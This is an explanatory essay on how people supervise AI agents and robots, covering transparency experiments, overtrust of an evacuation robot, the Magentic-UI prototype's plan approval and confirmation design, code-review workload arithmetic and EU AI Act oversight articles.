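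The first display showed only the plan. The second added the reasons for the plan, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The third added predictions and uncertainties, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, an Australian defence review (Bhaskara, 2017), gives the rates used to calculate the table. The table's last column combines the other two, using five right recommendations for every three wrong ones.

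| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

Both rates rose, so the students got better at telling good plans from bad ones rather than merely becoming more trusting or more suspicious. Seeing the agent's reasons helped them judge both right and wrong recommendations, while seeing its uncertainty helped mainly with the wrong ones. Students did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload. They trusted the agent's suggestions more when they saw the full display than when they saw only the plan.

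This is among the clearest evidence that transparency can improve supervision, but the task suited transparency. The agent went wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Students received this kind of information in messages, so they could compare the agent's reasons with it. The supporting information on the display was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas many real systems would give faulty reasons for a faulty plan.

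The agent was also wrong unusually often. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and students did better than that with all three displays. If students using the full display kept accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones at the same rates, they would do worse than blind agreement once the agent was right more than about 88 per cent of the time. Supervision would then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did more harm than rejecting a good one. Those rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

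### When extra information stops helping

In some other experiments, transparency slowed people down. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview of three projects based on Chen's model, describes Stowers and colleagues' replication of Mercado's study. People again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but they took significantly longer to decide. The overview also cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, in which showing a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but increased their workload and the time they took.

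In another of the three projects, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy while the participant watched for threats and answered messages. One version gave only the recommendation. A second added the reason (such as dense fog ahead), and a third also showed how old the information was (such as one hour).

Bhaskara reports that people accepted fewer bad recommendations when they saw the reasons for them, and were no more likely to reject good ones. Also showing how old the information was removed this benefit. The researchers suspect that people struggled to interpret the age, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened.

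Trust ratings were lowest for the version that gave only the reason, which was the version that led to the best decisions.

The benefit also depended on what people already knew. In a second RoboLeader experiment, where participants could see information about both the original and the proposed route, the agent's reasons seemed to harm the performance of people who rated themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

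The third project measured situation awareness directly. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. The simulation paused periodically so that researchers could ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. When the display included predictions as well as reasons, people were better at understanding the robot's reasons and anticipating its future state. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement.

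These effects were modest, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), an earlier experiment by the same group, found no improvement in situation awareness. Neither result shows whether a supervisor would step in at the right time, because a person can know what a robot will do next without realising the action is a mistake.

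*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments. On balance, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents at work. Results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. This conclusion does not extend to people who only monitored a system, the job that most worried Bainbridge in her account of the ironies of automation.

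Most of the experiments described so far used students or simple simulations. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators on interpreting information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. This makes it less likely that only novices benefit, though interpreting a display is easier than taking command of a ship.

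### Following a robot that has already failed

A supervisor can also learn about a machine by watching it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether seeing a robot fail would stop people from relying on it in an emergency. Each participant first interacted with the robot in an ordinary task. The researchers then simulated a fire with alarms and artificial smoke, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions.

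Everyone followed the robot, including people who had already seen it make mistakes. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team had expected only some people to follow it.

A visible failure therefore doesn't always reduce people's reliance on a robot. People may have followed this one because they thought a robot built for emergencies would do better in a real one, or because they doubted that researchers would let them come to harm. A fire alarm also leaves people little time to reconsider what they saw a few minutes earlier, and following a robot that points somewhere is an easy choice. The result shows that people will follow a fallible robot under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in a burning building.

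The earlier mistakes also differed from the warnings in Mercado's experiment, where students saw the agent's uncertainty about a particular plan when they had to accept or reject it. People in the evacuation had to apply their memory of one task to another. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either always work perfectly or clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning. However, a robot that has misread the building's layout and not detected the mistake may still point to the wrong door without warning.

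In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024), one of the researchers, still described a tendency for people to rely on robots during evacuations when they should not.

### Supervising an agent on a computer

Software agents raise similar problems in offices and homes. These AI systems browse the web, write and run code, and use other tools. A task can take from a few minutes to several hours, and some actions, such as sending a payment, are hard to undo. The person supervising them usually has other work and doesn't want to watch.

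*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype built at Microsoft to study how people can supervise software agents. The prototype combines plan approval, a progress display, a log of actions and pauses for confirmation.

The agent first writes its plan as a short list of steps in ordinary English, which the user can edit before approving. Suppose she asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. If she knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger, she can change that step before the agent wastes any time. She can tell the agent what she expects, whereas a robot using explicable planning has to guess.

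The designers had the agent write its plan in plain English because users can understand and edit it, although a computer program would have allowed more complicated plans. The agent works from the same list that the user sees, so the plan is more than an explanation added afterwards. But the plan leaves many details open, such as which website the agent will use to "find the ticket prices."

Once the user accepts the plan, a progress bar shows how many steps the agent has finished. The user can watch the agent's web browser, pause the work at any time or take over the mouse. The actions for each finished step collapse under a heading, which the user can open to read the text and see screenshots. If the agent needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again.

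A component called the action guard decides when to stop for confirmation. Developers put each kind of action into one of three groups:

- Actions that can always be undone or have no lasting effect, such as scrolling, go ahead.
- Actions that can never be undone, such as uploading a file, require the user's approval.
- Actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, go to a separate language model, which decides whether to ask the user.

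The last group is the difficult one because a click may either open a menu or buy a plane ticket. If the second model wrongly classifies a click as harmless, the user won't get the chance to stop it.

### What did people notice?

Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for an hour. All were somewhat familiar with AI agents, but none had used this one. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The researchers watched, asked the participants to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

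| Design | What participants found useful | What they complained about |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | They could add their own preferences, and found this easy | Some plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step |
| Progress display | They could see when the agent was repeating itself | Some found it hard to catch up after looking away |
| Action log | Screenshots showed the main events | Some of the text was too long, and code confused people who couldn't program |
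| Confirmation | They wanted it for payments and emails | Half said it was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping basket |

Participants did notice mistakes. One saw that the agent had chosen Monday prices after being told to find weekend prices. Another realised that, when it looked up the aquarium's prices, the agent had assumed her family lived outside Washington state. Such errors are easy to recognise because the user already knows what she asked for and where she lives.

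People did not always correct the errors they noticed. One person saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Another saw that it had taken the aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Both cases would count as successes if error detection were measured by what people notice, although the second person accepted prices she had good reason to doubt. The first decision was more reasonable, since a missing recipe does little harm.

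People also checked in different ways. One participant read the code and looked at every screenshot, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Several waited for the final answer, and others investigated only if something in it looked wrong. People in this last group would catch an absurd price but miss a plausible one from an out-of-date page.

Safeguards may also have made some people less watchful. One participant felt confident leaving several tasks to run because the system seemed to have "a lot of safeguards", but had used it for less than an hour, too short a time to learn whether the safeguards worked. Another said that watching the whole time would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

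The study was too small to estimate how often people miss errors, and it did not compare Magentic-UI with a version that lacked these designs. It also didn't separate the time spent approving plans from time spent reading logs or answering questions. Eight of the 12 participants complained about delays, but the delays came partly from the model and the software. Most participants found the system easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

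### How often should an agent stop and ask?

The complaints about shopping baskets suggest a rule for confirmations. Asking is worthwhile when:

chance that the action is wrong × chance that the user notices × harm prevented > cost of the interruption

Adding the wrong pizza to a basket does almost no harm because the user can remove it, so interrupting them even briefly is hard to justify. Paying for the wrong pizza does more harm, and sending a confidential file to a stranger does even more.

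The number of confirmation requests also matters. If an agent clicks 50 buttons and the user takes ten seconds to confirm each click, she spends more than eight minutes on confirmations. Asking about only the two clicks that matter would take 20 seconds of her time, and she would be more likely to read both requests. A confirmation box is a mild form of cognitive forcing, but users can easily get into the habit of dismissing it without thinking.

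Some participants wanted the agent to interrupt them to ask about their budget or diet before recommending restaurants, and two preferred to get all the questions at once. They also disliked being asked to approve a change of plan they had just requested. People seemed to mind an interruption less when their answer could change the result.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent with other language models simulating users. On 162 tasks that required research, file handling and similar skills, the agent succeeded 30.3 per cent of the time alone and 51.9 per cent of the time with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, although it relied on the user for the final answer in 18 per cent.

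This shows that an agent can benefit a lot from occasional help. It is weak evidence about oversight, because the simulated user mostly responded when the agent was stuck, and a person supervising an agent also has to catch the mistakes it makes when it isn't stuck. The simulated user was also a language model that read every plan, whereas a real user may get bored and skip some. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

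The time an agent spends on a task might help users decide which tasks to check. When Magentic-UI worked alone on a set of web-browsing tasks, the median time was 114 seconds for tasks it got right and 237 seconds for tasks it got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that it probably tried several approaches before failing. A progress display could flag tasks that take unusually long, but users who relied on the flag would miss mistakes the agent made quickly.

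### Who has time to review the work?

Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks at once and marks each one that needs her attention. Mozannar and colleagues think this could make even mediocre agents useful, because many can make partial progress while she does something else. They acknowledge that her ability to oversee them all then becomes the limit.

Programmers face the same problem when agents write code that a colleague has to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company's "2x" mandate, is named after this mismatch between writing and reviewing speed.

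Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day and spends 30 minutes on each change to a program, so she can review ten. One change in ten contains a fault, and she catches 80 per cent of faults. On average, one fault reaches her each day, and she misses one every five days.

Now AI doubles the number of changes to 20 a day. If she keeps working as carefully as before, the queue of unreviewed changes grows by ten every day. If she halves the time she spends on each change, she can keep up, but she may catch only half of the faults. Two faults now reach her each day, so she would miss one. The company would then produce twice as many changes and let through five times as many faults, even though AI's code is no worse than the code people wrote before.

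If clearer code and a short list of tests let the reviewer check a change just as well in 15 minutes, she could handle all 20 changes and miss 0.4 faults a day, the same share as before. The agent might need twice as long to write such code, but that would be worthwhile for a company with idle computers and a long queue of reviews, because the reviewer's time limits how fast the work gets done.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer catches the same share of faults in half the time. Tidy code can still do the wrong thing, and an agent's summary might lead her to skip the faulty part. A company could check this by planting a few known faults and counting how many the reviewers find, as researchers do in experiments on error detection. Counting approved changes would measure only how quickly reviewers approve them.

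### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will regulate some of these design choices. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that companies and public bodies use to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, but would not normally include an agent that orders pizzas.

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and the arrangements for human oversight.

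Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
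- intervene or stop it safely

The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The articles don't prescribe a particular display or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A stop button would help a provider meet the last requirement in the list, but overseers may not use it. In Robinette's evacuation, everyone followed the robot even though they were free to ignore it. To find out whether oversight is effective, a provider would have to mix wrong outputs in with right ones, at the pace of the real job, and count how many of the wrong ones overseers stopped.
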